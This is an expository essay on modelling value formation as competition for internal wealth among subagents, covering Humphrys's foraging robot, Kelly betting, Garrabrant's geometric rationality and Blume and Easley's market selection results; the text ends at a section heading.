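# Competition for wealth among internal subagents as a model of how values form

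## The idea in outline and the concepts it uses

A learning system, whether a brain or a computer program, can be described as a collection of smaller parts that compete for influence over the whole. In the economic version of this description, each part holds a balance in an internal currency. The balance grows when the part predicts well or recommends an action that turns out well, and it shrinks when the part makes an error or spends currency on influence. A part is called a subagent if it can be described as having its own predictions, recommendations or goals. A subagent's balance is its wealth, and its fraction of the total wealth is its wealth share.

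Computer scientists have built programs on this principle since the 1980s. Some researchers now apply it to value formation, the process by which a learning system acquires its values. Here, a goal is what one subagent pursues, and values are what the whole system pursues. If wealth gives subagents influence, the way it moves among them may help determine the system's values.

### A foraging robot with three accounts

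In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) simulated a robot on a grid with a nest, scattered pieces of food and randomly moving predators. The robot can carry one piece of food at a time and drop it only at the nest. Three subagents steer it, and each learns from its own reward: one for picking up food, one for arriving at the nest, and one for losing sight of a predator. None of them senses the whole situation. In *Movie demo of W-learning in the Ant World problem*, Humphrys describes how the robot behaves when each subagent has sole control. The food subagent finds a piece of food and then wanders, because it cannot sense the nest. The nest subagent heads home, then steps out and back in to earn its arrival reward again. The predator subagent moves away from any predator in sight and ignores food. Together they forage well. With the best of 125 combinations of reward sizes, the robot gathered 7.22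 pieces of food per 100 steps and met a predator about once every 2,000 steps.

In Humphrys's model, the subagent with the largest weight takes control at each step. A subagent's weight is an estimate of how much reward it loses when another subagent is in control. The subagents have no wealth, and a long record of good advice does not increase a subagent's weight.

The robot can be turned into an economic model by giving each subagent an account with 10 units and selling control of the next stretch of movement to the highest bidder. In this example, each delivery of food brings in 5 units from outside. The food subagent pays 1 unit for control and finds a piece of food. The nest subagent then buys control from the food subagent for 3 units, steers the robot home and collects the 5. Both accounts now hold 12 units. The food subagent could not have made the delivery itself, but it profited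 because it left the robot in a position that another subagent would pay for.

The predator subagent still has 10 units, but a small change to the accounting could eliminate it. If each subagent paid rent of half a unit per trip and was deleted when its balance fell below zero, the predator subagent would be gone after 21 trips without a predator, and the robot would have lost its only means of escape.

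### Four design choices

Four choices define any model of this kind: what the subagents are, what earns wealth, what wealth buys, and how newcomers enter.

Subagents can be almost anything that produces a prediction or a recommendation. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) defines a subagent as any program that takes an observation and returns an action and a bid. The program need not have a goal. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes each subagent out of two written instructions to the same large language model. One specifies which situations call for the subagent, and the other specifies how it should act. The model never changes, so subagents differ only in their instructions and bids.

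Subagents can gain wealth from accurate predictions, as when a bet pays out, or from useful actions. *Economy of Minds* uses actions. The highest bidder among the eligible subagents acts, pays its bid *b* to the subagent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward *r* from the environment, so its wealth changes by *r* − *b*. The toy robot above uses the same rule. The choice matters for values because a subagent that predicts well but never acts can grow rich if wealth comes from predictions, but earns nothing if it comes from actions.

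Models that share the vocabulary of wealth differ in what wealth gives a subagent. It may give the subagent more weight in the system's predictions. Suppose a subagent with three quarters of the wealth gives a predator's appearance a probability of 0.8, and another with the remaining quarter gives it 0.4. A weighted average yields 0.7. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, favour a logarithmic pool, which raises each subagent's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1 across outcomes. This yields about 0.72. They take the weights as given, while an economic model adds a rule for changing them.

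Wealth may instead buy control of actions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cap every bid at the bidder's wealth, so a subagent with 3 units and a plan worth 5 can bid at most 3, and a richer rival with a worse plan may outbid it. Qi and colleagues set no cap. Each subagent's bid stays fixed from its first auction, and its wealth determines only whether it stays in the population and whether the system makes variants of it. Richard Ngo's model of internal traders goes further and lets wealth buy votes on what the system values.

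Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add new subagents one at a time, each with a starting allowance. In *Economy of Minds*, a newcomer bids slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction it can enter, which guarantees it one trial. Some newcomers are modified copies of rich subagents, and others are attempts to correct bankrupt ones. Entry rules limit what the market can select. Without newcomers, only goals present at the start can prevail. If the system copies its richest subagents, it copies their goals along with their skills.

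### Goals, or only accuracy and skill?

The central question about such a system is whether, in the long run, subagents gain wealth because of their goals or only because of their accurate beliefs and useful skills. A precise version of the question compares the wealth shares of two subagents with the same beliefs and skills but different goals as trade continues. If one subagent's share tends to zero whatever the starting balances, the market selects between the goals. If neither share does, the market selects only for accuracy and skill, and the goals that remain are those the accurate and skilled subagents happened to have.

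The robot example shows why the answer is not obvious. Compare the nest subagent, whose goal is to arrive at the nest, with a rival whose goal is to deliver food. While the robot is carrying food home, both recommend the same moves and earn the same 5 units. Their behavior differs only after the robot arrives. If the nest subagent then pays for control to make the robot leave the nest and re-enter it, the robot delivers no food, no outside reward comes in, and the subagent's balance falls. A goal can affect a subagent's wealth only through what the subagent does and how much it spends, so trade cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions and the same spending.

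The question also makes sense only if a subagent's goal can be distinguished from its beliefs. Lee and colleagues start by giving each subagent a probability distribution over outcomes and a separate welfare function that scores how good each outcome is for it. For most of their results, they then set welfare equal to the logarithm of the subagent's own probability, so that it prefers the outcomes it considers more likely. This idea comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. When welfare is defined this way, accurate subagents and subagents with a particular goal are no longer distinct competitors for wealth, so the central question loses its meaning.

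### Goals, beliefs and learning in numbers

Economists usually represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. An act's expected utility is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome (Briggs 2014, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Suppose a distant patch holds 10 pieces of food with probability 0.3 and is otherwise empty, while a nearby patch always holds 2. If utility is the number of pieces, the distant patch has an expected utility of 3 and is the better choice. A utility function that counts only encounters with predators could rank the patches the other way.

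The discount factor is the weight given to the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5 now; at 0.5, it is worth about 0.01. Subagents with different discount factors may steer a system toward different outcomes over time. A comment on the essay *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives the example of someone who drinks at a party and cannot work the next morning. That morning, the far-sighted motive to work is a reason to prevent the next such evening, while the short-sighted motive to drink gives the person little reason to oppose the precaution.

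Beliefs enter these models as prices. On the standard interpretation, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson set out, a person who would either buy or sell, at price C, a bet that pays S if a proposition is true has a degree of belief of C/S in that proposition. For example, someone who would either buy or sell, for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains believes in rain to degree 0.3. Titelbaum traces the definition to Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 identified degrees of belief with betting rates. The prices in an internal market can therefore serve as its probabilities, even if no single subagent holds them.

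Bayesian updating revises probabilities on new evidence by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling. Suppose that food lies north of the nest on 80% of trips. The figure is 70% under hypothesis A and 50% under hypothesis B, and the robot starts with equal confidence in both. One find in the north raises the probability of A to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.58. A find in the south would have lowered it to about 0.38. When bettors follow Kelly's rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, their wealth shares change in the same way.

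Neither hypothesis is right, but A is closer, and relative entropy measures by how much. For true probabilities p and believed probabilities q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) · ln( p(o)/q(o) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. It is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere. With p at 0.8 for north and 0.2 for south, A scores about 0.026 and B about 0.193. The gap, 0.167, is the average rate per trip at which the logarithm of the odds moves towards A. After 30 trips it adds up to odds of roughly 150 to 1, so a modest advantage in accuracy becomes overwhelming if the same kind of bet recurs often enough.

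Pareto optimality is a way to judge outcomes for subagents with different goals without favouring any of them. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available change would make one subagent better off without making another worse off. Suppose three plans are available, giving the food and predator subagents utilities of (6, 2), (4, 5) and (3, 4). The plan worth (3, 4) is not Pareto optimal, since (4, 5) is better for both. The other two plans are both Pareto optimal, and the standard does not rank one above the other. *Selection processes for subagents* points out that a competitive market may settle on very different Pareto-optimal outcomes depending on who held the wealth at the start, and that one utility function generally cannot describe the market's behaviour. The values of a market-like system could therefore depend partly on its initial balances as well as on any later selection.

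Lee and colleagues prove a related limit on agreement. In their framework, a subagent gains from joining a group if its average welfare is higher when outcomes are drawn from the group's pooled distribution than when they are drawn from its own. If a subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, pooling beliefs by a weighted average can never make every member better off, while logarithmic pooling can do so only when there are at least three possible outcomes.

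In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Humphrys's subagents use a form called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 0, the best next action has a value of 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the system moves halfway, the new estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 3.25. In this way, the value of a distant reward spreads back to earlier actions, much as the nest subagent's payment spread backwards.

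Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes a system's adjustable numbers in whatever direction most quickly reduces its error. For example, if the error is (w − 3)² and w is 1, the slope is −4, and subtracting 0.1 times the slope moves w to 1.4. Developers use this method to train language models to give high probability to the text in their training data, which amounts to reducing relative entropy. Gradient descent involves no accounts or bids, so any resemblance to a market has to come from its effects.

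### Parts, separate agents and designers

When a subagent goes bankrupt, it has no owner to replace it, so its influence disappears from the system and what the system pursues may change. Bankruptcy has a different effect when the competitors belong to separate owners. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed markets for software spread across many computers, in which programs serve owners with different goals. If one of those programs goes bankrupt, its owner loses money but keeps the same goals and can write another program.

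Internal selection also differs from a designer teaching a system its values. A teacher corrects the system towards a chosen target, whereas the designer of an internal economy sets the source of reward, the starting balances and the rules of entry, and the values emerge from trade. In practice the two overlap, because whoever sets the rewards largely decides which behaviour earns wealth. Rewards had a similar influence in Humphrys's robot, even though its subagents had no wealth. Rewards of 0.7 for food, 0.1 for the nest and 0.5 for escape produced his best forager. When he changed the food reward to 0.3 and the escape reward to 0.9, the same three subagents met no predators and gathered only 0.05 pieces of food per 100 steps.

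### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor is Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In its *Prologue*, Minsky proposes to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". In the section *Cross-Exclusion*, he imagines a central marketplace where the most urgent goal takes control. The flaw he finds is that an animal both hungry and thirsty would take one bite of food, leave for the distant lake, take one sip and turn back. In *Magnitude and Marketplace*, he suggests that parts of the brain might keep accounts with one another, and that the pleasure of success might be their currency. George Ainslie, in his "picoeconomics", treated conflicts of motive within a person as a small internal economy. In computing, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh trace the line from John Holland's "bucket brigade" of bidding rules to Eric Baum's Hayek machine, which Baum presented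 in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), and on to logical induction, which sets probabilities by an internal market.

An old objection to theories of inner agents, noted in Ribbonfarm's *The Government Within* (2013), is that they lead to infinite regress: if it takes agents to explain a mind, something must explain the agents. Minsky answered this by making the parts mindless. That works for a rule that only turns the robot towards visible food, but it is less convincing for *Economy of Minds*, where every subagent is itself a large language model with a set of instructions.

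## Betting, Kelly's rule and wealth as a record of accuracy

In the simplest internal economy, subagents do nothing but bet on what will happen. They don't compete over actions, so a subagent's wealth depends only on its predictions and how much it stakes on them. Even a well-informed subagent can lose everything by betting too heavily.

### How much to stake

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone offers even odds on every toss. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of its wealth on heads multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after heads and by 1 − f after tails. Over many tosses, the logarithm of its wealth grows at an average rate per toss of

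G(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

The growth rate G peaks where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. At that stake, G is about 0.020 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), or roughly 2% a round, and wealth doubles about every 34 rounds. The rate is negative for stakes above about 39%. If a bettor stakes half its wealth each round, that wealth shrinks at 0.034 nats a round, even though every bet is favourable.

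John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found this rule while looking for a practical meaning for the capacity of a communication channel. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler whose private wire reports the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is noisy and correct only 60% of the time, the gambler faces the same odds as the coin bettor. Kelly proved that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's wealth equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, here about 0.029 bits (0.020 nats) a game.

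The growth rate is also the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the prices. Even odds mean a price of 0.5 for a claim that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. At the best stake, the growth factors are 1.2 = 0.6/0.5 for heads and 0.8 = 0.4/0.5 for tails, so G = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), which is the formula for that relative entropy.

Kelly's general rule covers any number of outcomes, provided that the bettor can bet on each one separately and the bookmaker takes no cut. The bettor divides its whole wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and ignores the odds on offer. With 100 dollars on the coin, it puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails. At even odds 40 dollars on each side cancel, which leaves the familiar 20 on heads. For true probabilities p, prices q and a bettor with beliefs b, the growth rate becomes

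Σ p(o) · ln( b(o)/q(o) ) = D(p‖q) − D(p‖b).

A bettor therefore gets richer only if its beliefs are closer to the truth than the prices are. A bettor who thinks the coin lands heads 70% of the time is right that the coin favors heads, but stakes 40% of its wealth on each toss and slowly loses money.

Staking everything each round maximises expected wealth, multiplying it by 1.2 a round, against 1.04 under Kelly's rule. After ten rounds from 100 dollars, the all-in bettor has an expected 619 dollars and the Kelly bettor 148. But the all-in bettor has only a 0.6% chance of holding 102,400 dollars and otherwise has nothing, while the Kelly bettor's median result is 122 dollars. As the rounds continue, the all-in bettor's expected wealth keeps rising, but its chance of still having any money tends to zero.

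Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake fixed fractions, and noted that wider comparisons remained to be proved. Breiman (1961) proved them in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. For any rival strategy, including one that changes with past results, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit. If both start with equal wealth, the expected value of that limit is at most 1. Breiman also showed that, as a target fortune grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it.

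### The price as an average and wealth as a posterior

So far the prices have come from outside. In an internal market, the subagents' own bets set the prices, and wealth then behaves like a probability. Blume and Easley (2006) work through the case with two outcomes in *The Market Organism*, and the same reasoning applies to more than two.

Let trader i hold a wealth share rᵢ and give outcome o the probability pᵢ(o). Every trader spends the same fraction of its wealth on consumption and divides the rest among the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. When an outcome occurs, those who staked on it share the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. The stakes on o make up a fraction

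q(o) = Σ rᵢ · pᵢ(o)

of the pot, so a unit staked on o returns 1/q(o) if o occurs. The price of a claim to one unit is thus q(o), the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth. Trader i had staked a share rᵢ · pᵢ(o) of the pot on o, and its new wealth share is

rᵢ′ = rᵢ · pᵢ(o) / q(o).

Dividing this by the same expression for trader j gives

rᵢ′/rⱼ′ = (rᵢ/rⱼ) · ( pᵢ(o)/pⱼ(o) ).

Each outcome multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that outcome. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses in the same way. If each trader's starting share of wealth is the prior probability that the trader's model is correct, the later shares are exactly the posterior probabilities, and the price is the prediction of a Bayesian who averages the models' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

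This happens even if no trader learns anything. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) simulated 100 traders with equal wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in ten of which the event occurred, wealth was concentrated among traders whose beliefs were near two thirds. Its distribution matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started by treating all possible frequencies as equally likely. Over 150 rounds, transfers of wealth alone kept the market price close to the event's observed frequency.

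A trader's wealth is therefore a running score of its accuracy. A trader's loss in each round is −ln of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and the market's loss is −ln of that outcome's price. The logarithm of the trader's wealth share equals its starting value plus the market's total loss minus the trader's total loss. Because no share can exceed 1, Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that the market's total loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/r), where r is that trader's starting share. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most 4.6 nats, however long trading continues. This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

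The market can be inaccurate if all its traders are. Suppose a coin is fair, but one trader always gives heads a 60% chance and another always gives it 10%. Wealth shares of 80% and 20% would produce the correct price of 0.5, but the shares change as the traders bet. The relative entropies between the true odds and the traders' beliefs are about 0.02 and 0.51, so the 60% trader ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price tends to 0.6. Blume and Easley conclude that, in general, such a market converges on the least inaccurate trader and can misprice its assets forever.

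The derivation also requires a complete market, in which traders can bet on every outcome separately. Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets*, study assets that may pay out in several outcomes. A trader then can't just divide its stakes by outcome, and a strategy's success depends on the prices that other strategies create. In their model, the rule that resists invasion by newcomers divides wealth among assets in proportion to each one's expected share of total payoffs. With one asset per outcome, this rule reduces to betting one's beliefs.

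The wealth formula doesn't include goals. If two subagents have the same beliefs, the ratio of their wealth never changes, even if one would spend its money on food and the other on safety from predators. The market selects for accuracy alone, because the derivation fixes how much each subagent saves and how it bets.

### Two bettors and Marge

The same arithmetic makes a group of Kelly bettors indistinguishable from a single one to an outside observer. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, gives an example with a coin in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022). Bettors A and B have 100 dollars each. A gives heads a probability of 60% and B gives it 10%. Marge has 200 dollars and no opinion of her own about coins, but she knows what A and B believe and thinks them equally likely to be right, so her probability of heads is 35%. A house takes bets on either side at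 even odds, and the first toss lands heads.

| | A | B | A and B together | Marge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth before round 1 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Probability of heads | 60% | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Net bet | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Wealth after heads | $120 | $20 | $140 | $140 |
| New probability of heads | 60% | 10% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Net bet in round 2 | $24 on heads | $16 on tails | $8 on heads | $8 on heads |

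A and B each hold one hypothesis and never revise it, while Marge holds both and updates. Heads was six times as likely under A's hypothesis as under B's, so she now favors A's hypothesis by 6 to 1, and her probability of heads rises to 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70. A and B together reach the same probability because A now has six times as much money as B.

Garrabrant splits the pair's bets into a joint bet with the house and a private bet between A and B. The joint bet puts 60 dollars on tails and loses, which leaves 140. The private bet determines how much of that each of them controls. The pair's average price for heads is 0.35, so A's half share becomes 0.5 × 0.6/0.35 = 6/7, which is 120 of the 140 dollars. When Marge changes her mind, the same transfer happens between two of her hypotheses.

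This equivalence disappears if everyone bets all their money on the outcome they think is more likely. A's 100 dollars on heads and B's 100 dollars on tails cancel, while Marge puts 200 dollars on tails. The result then depends on whether A and B count as one bettor or two, and a faction can gain by changing how bettors are grouped. Garrabrant compares this all-in betting to majority rule and Kelly betting to proportional representation, where a hypothesis with 40% of the probability controls 40% of the money.

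### Bargaining between possible selves

Garrabrant uses the comparison to argue for Kelly's rule without appealing to repeated bets. Before the toss, A could become either a person who sees heads or a person who sees tails. If these possible selves own A's 100 dollars in proportion to their probabilities, the heads self has 60 dollars to bet on heads and the tails self has 40 to bet on tails. The net bet is again 20 dollars on heads, and it would be the same even if the coin were never tossed again.

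A fee makes the two selves' separate bets wasteful. Suppose a winning dollar now earns only 95 cents. With 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, A finishes with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. The selves could both do at least as well by cancelling their opposing bets before going to the house, but they would need a way to divide the savings. Garrabrant's answer is Nash bargaining, a rule that picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Here "no agreement" means no money, and each gain carries an exponent equal to that self's probability. The selves therefore maximise

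(wealth after heads)^0.6 × (wealth after tails)^0.4.

The logarithm of this product is the expected logarithm of wealth, so the bargain follows Kelly's rule. A bets about 17.89 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. A still finishes with 117 dollars after heads, but now has 82.11 dollars after tails.

The product is a geometric average, with the probabilities as exponents. At even odds without a fee, the Kelly bet has a geometric average of 102.03 dollars, compared with 100 for not betting and zero for staking everything. In *Geometric Rationality*, the essay collection that includes the Marge example, Garrabrant uses the title as a name for a family of methods that tend to maximise such averages. These include Kelly betting, Nash bargaining, Thompson sampling (choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one) and arguably Bayesian updating.

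### Betting less than Kelly

Many gamblers and investors stake only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, usually because the full stake makes their wealth too volatile. On the 60% coin, a half-Kelly bettor stakes 10% of their wealth and still gets about three quarters of the maximum growth rate. Fractional Kelly betting is also a way of deferring partly to the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a probability equal to λ times one's own plus (1 − λ) times the market's.

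Garrabrant points out that a half-Kelly bettor does not adjust its deference to the market as a Bayesian would. He describes the bettor as two agents with half the wealth each. One bets on the bettor's own view, and the other trusts the market and does not bet. Suppose they start with 100 dollars in total and the first agent stakes 10 of its 50 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the agents have 60 and 50 dollars. A Bayesian would leave the money there, because the win is a reason to trust the bettor's own view more, and would stake 12 dollars next time. The half-Kelly bettor stakes 11, as if the first agent had given the second 5 dollars so that each had 55. After tails, the transfer goes the other way. If the bettor's own view keeps beating the market, the transfers add up to a subsidy for trusting the market, which Garrabrant considers sensible for someone who doubts their own ability to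 update correctly.

In an internal market, such transfers would make wealth a less reliable record of accuracy. When Beygelzimer and colleagues reduced every trader's stake to a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread than a Bayesian posterior, and the price kept moving after the observed frequency had settled. The price behaved like a frequency count in which each outcome weighs 4% less than the one after it. Giving older outcomes less weight might help if the world changes, but it wastes evidence if the world stays the same.

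### Objections to the long-run argument

Kelly and Breiman's case for Kelly's rule rests on repeated bets. Logarithms of wealth add up from one bet to the next, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly insisted that this was the reason for the rule, and that it had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. The argument depends on the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings. In Kelly's example, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

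In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson grants that someone who follows Kelly's rule and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him over enough plays. He still rejects the rule because he prefers to act on his own taste for risk. Abram Demski makes a similar objection in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*. If every extra dollar is worth the same to a bettor, staking everything is correct whether there is one round or a thousand, because the calculation of expected wealth already includes the chance of going broke. Demski concludes that Kelly's rule appeals to people mainly because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are, roughly as a logarithm implies.

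Others have tried to justify Kelly's rule by repeated betting alone. In the blog post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argues that the rule follows from the bettor's long-run aims and doesn't require utility to be logarithmic in money. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2011) argues that a gambler should care about growth over time rather than an average over parallel worlds, and derives a formula equivalent to logarithmic utility. Demski considers this derivation ad hoc because Peters has to choose which quantity to average over time, and choosing the growth ratio already introduces the logarithm.

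The long-run argument is incomplete as advice to a person, since it doesn't account for what the person wants money for. This matters less for an internal economy, because a subagent that stakes everything will almost surely lose its wealth and influence, whether or not the gamble was right by its own standards. But the argument depends on reinvestment. Giving subagents a fresh allowance every round and letting them carry nothing over would remove the pressure against reckless stakes.

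A more serious difficulty is that wealth can take a long time to reflect accuracy. After 100 tosses of the 60% coin, a Kelly bettor has about an 18% chance of holding less than it started with. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. The median Kelly bettor turned $1,000 into $17,269, but the unluckiest finished with $18. With half-Kelly stakes, the median was $8,043 and the minimum $145. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that Kelly's advantage can take a very long time to appear when risks are high, though a moderate number of plays is enough when they are low. If an internal market has few bets or very noisy ones, a lucky subagent could therefore hold most of the wealth for a long time.

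### Objections to the bargaining argument

Garrabrant's argument applies to a single bet, so it avoids the problem of time, but it assumes that possible selves are entitled to money in proportion to their probability. He acknowledges that a dollar held by the heads self is worth 1.5 times as much in expectation as one held by the tails self, so taking everything from the tails self would maximise expected value. Someone who doesn't consider that unfair has no reason to bargain.

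The result also depends on what each self would receive without an agreement. Garrabrant sets this amount at zero. If each self could instead count on 50 dollars, they would bargain over only the remaining 100 of the 200 dollars at stake across the two outcomes. The heads self would finish with 110 dollars and the tails self with 90, and the bet would fall to 10 dollars, half of Kelly's. The argument therefore relies heavily on setting the amount at zero, which neither the coin nor the bettor's beliefs determine.

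The bargain produces Kelly's rule only if each self values every additional dollar equally. If the selves have logarithmic utility, bargaining leads them to maximise roughly the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth, so they bet less than Kelly's rule recommends. Garrabrant notices this and hesitates to endorse it, partly because a group of such bettors would no longer behave like a single bettor.

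The method conflicts with standard decision theory when it is extended from money to choices that cannot be divided. Suppose two equally weighted subagents want different things. One option gives the first subagent a utility of 1 and the second 0, and the other option does the reverse. The geometric average of the subagents' utilities is 0 for either option. A coin flip between the options gives each subagent an expected utility of 0.5, so its geometric average is 0.5. The combined system therefore strictly prefers the coin flip to either of its results, which a maximiser of expected utility never does. One defence is that the system values a fair chance for both subagents, but then fairness is one of its values and does not follow from accurate betting.

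## Which traders survive in a market

So far every trader has saved the same fraction of its wealth and bet its beliefs, so its goals could not affect its wealth. Economists have also studied markets in which traders decide how much to save and what to buy according to what they want. In these markets, a cautious trader and a reckless one with the same beliefs would hold different investments. The central result is that, under certain conditions, such differences don't affect which traders survive, and survival depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are.

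### The market selection hypothesis

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift resources towards rational decision-makers. It began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits, after critics objected that managers lack the information to do so. In 1950 Armen Alchian replied that a firm's reasoning doesn't matter, because competition removes firms that make losses. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits, since those that come closest will prosper and grow. Alchian had been more careful, comparing competition to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf", as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*.

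In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors. Cootner reasoned that better forecasters would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and pull prices towards true values.

For firms, the argument is weaker than it sounds. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who rely on a selection process should model it instead of assuming its result. Blume and Easley later built such a model and found his concern justified. A firm's profitability depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms hold the capital, so the process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

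Blume and Easley published the first general analysis for investors in 1992. They took each trader's rules for saving and investing as given, whether or not any sensible goal could produce them, and asked which rules accumulate wealth. The fittest rule is to save at the highest rate in the market and divide bets in proportion to the true probabilities. But a rational trader need not follow it. On the 60% coin at even odds, a trader that knows the true probability and maximises the expected square root of its wealth puts about 69% of its stake on heads. A rival that doesn't know the probability puts 55% on heads out of habit. The rival's bets are closer to the true probabilities, with a relative entropy of 0.005 against 0.019, so if both save the same fraction, the rival ends up with nearly all of their combined wealth.

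Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose their savings as well. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately then prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to every Pareto-optimal allocation in a broad class of economies and found that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

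### The assumptions

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, present the simplest version. A finite number of traders live forever and consume a single good. One of a finite set of outcomes occurs in each period, independently of the past and with fixed true probabilities p(o). Trader i has fixed beliefs pᵢ(o), a discount factor βᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ, which gives the value to the trader of consuming a certain amount in one period. The trader chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff according to its own beliefs. The result needs four further assumptions:

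- Markets are complete.
- The total supply of the good always stays between two fixed positive limits.
- Each additional unit of consumption is worth less to a trader than the last, and the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Every trader gives some positive probability to each outcome that can occur.

Traders also take prices as given, so nobody tries to manipulate the market.

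### Deriving the survival index

In a complete market, trade leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation, and any such allocation maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities for some fixed weights λᵢ. At the maximum, moving a little consumption from one trader to another can't increase the sum. After any sequence of t outcomes, the quantity

λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · Pᵢ · uᵢ′(cᵢ)

must therefore be the same for every trader. Pᵢ is the probability that trader i gave in advance to that sequence, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the trader's marginal utility, the value to it of a little more consumption. Setting the quantities for traders i and j equal and rearranging gives

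uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = (λⱼ/λᵢ) · (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ · (Pⱼ/Pᵢ).

The next step is to take logarithms and divide by t. The weights are constant, so their term shrinks to zero. The discount factors contribute ln βⱼ − ln βᵢ. By the law of large numbers, each outcome's frequency approaches its true probability, so the term for beliefs approaches Σ p(o) · ln( pⱼ(o)/pᵢ(o) ), which equals D(p‖pᵢ) − D(p‖pⱼ). Together,

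(1/t) · ln( uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) ) → sⱼ − sᵢ, where sᵢ = ln βᵢ − D(p‖pᵢ).

The number sᵢ is trader i's survival index. If trader j's index is higher, the ratio of trader i's marginal utility to trader j's grows without limit. Trader j can't consume more than the total supply, so its marginal utility can't tend to zero. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if its consumption tends to zero. So the consumption of any trader whose index is below the highest in the market tends to zero.

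The 2007 article explains the role of beliefs without algebra. Two traders with different fixed beliefs expect different long-run frequencies, so each believes that almost every infinite sequence the other expects is impossible. Each sells its claims to consumption on those sequences to buy more on the ones it expects. Only one kind of sequence occurs, and a trader who sold its claims on that kind ends up with nothing.

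If one trader has the highest index and the total supply of the good is constant, market prices converge to that trader's beliefs. The draft of *The Market Organism* misstates this corollary by referring to the trader with the "minimal" index. The theorem behind it requires the maximal index, and Blume and Easley use the correct word in their 2008 survey.

### Why payoff functions drop out

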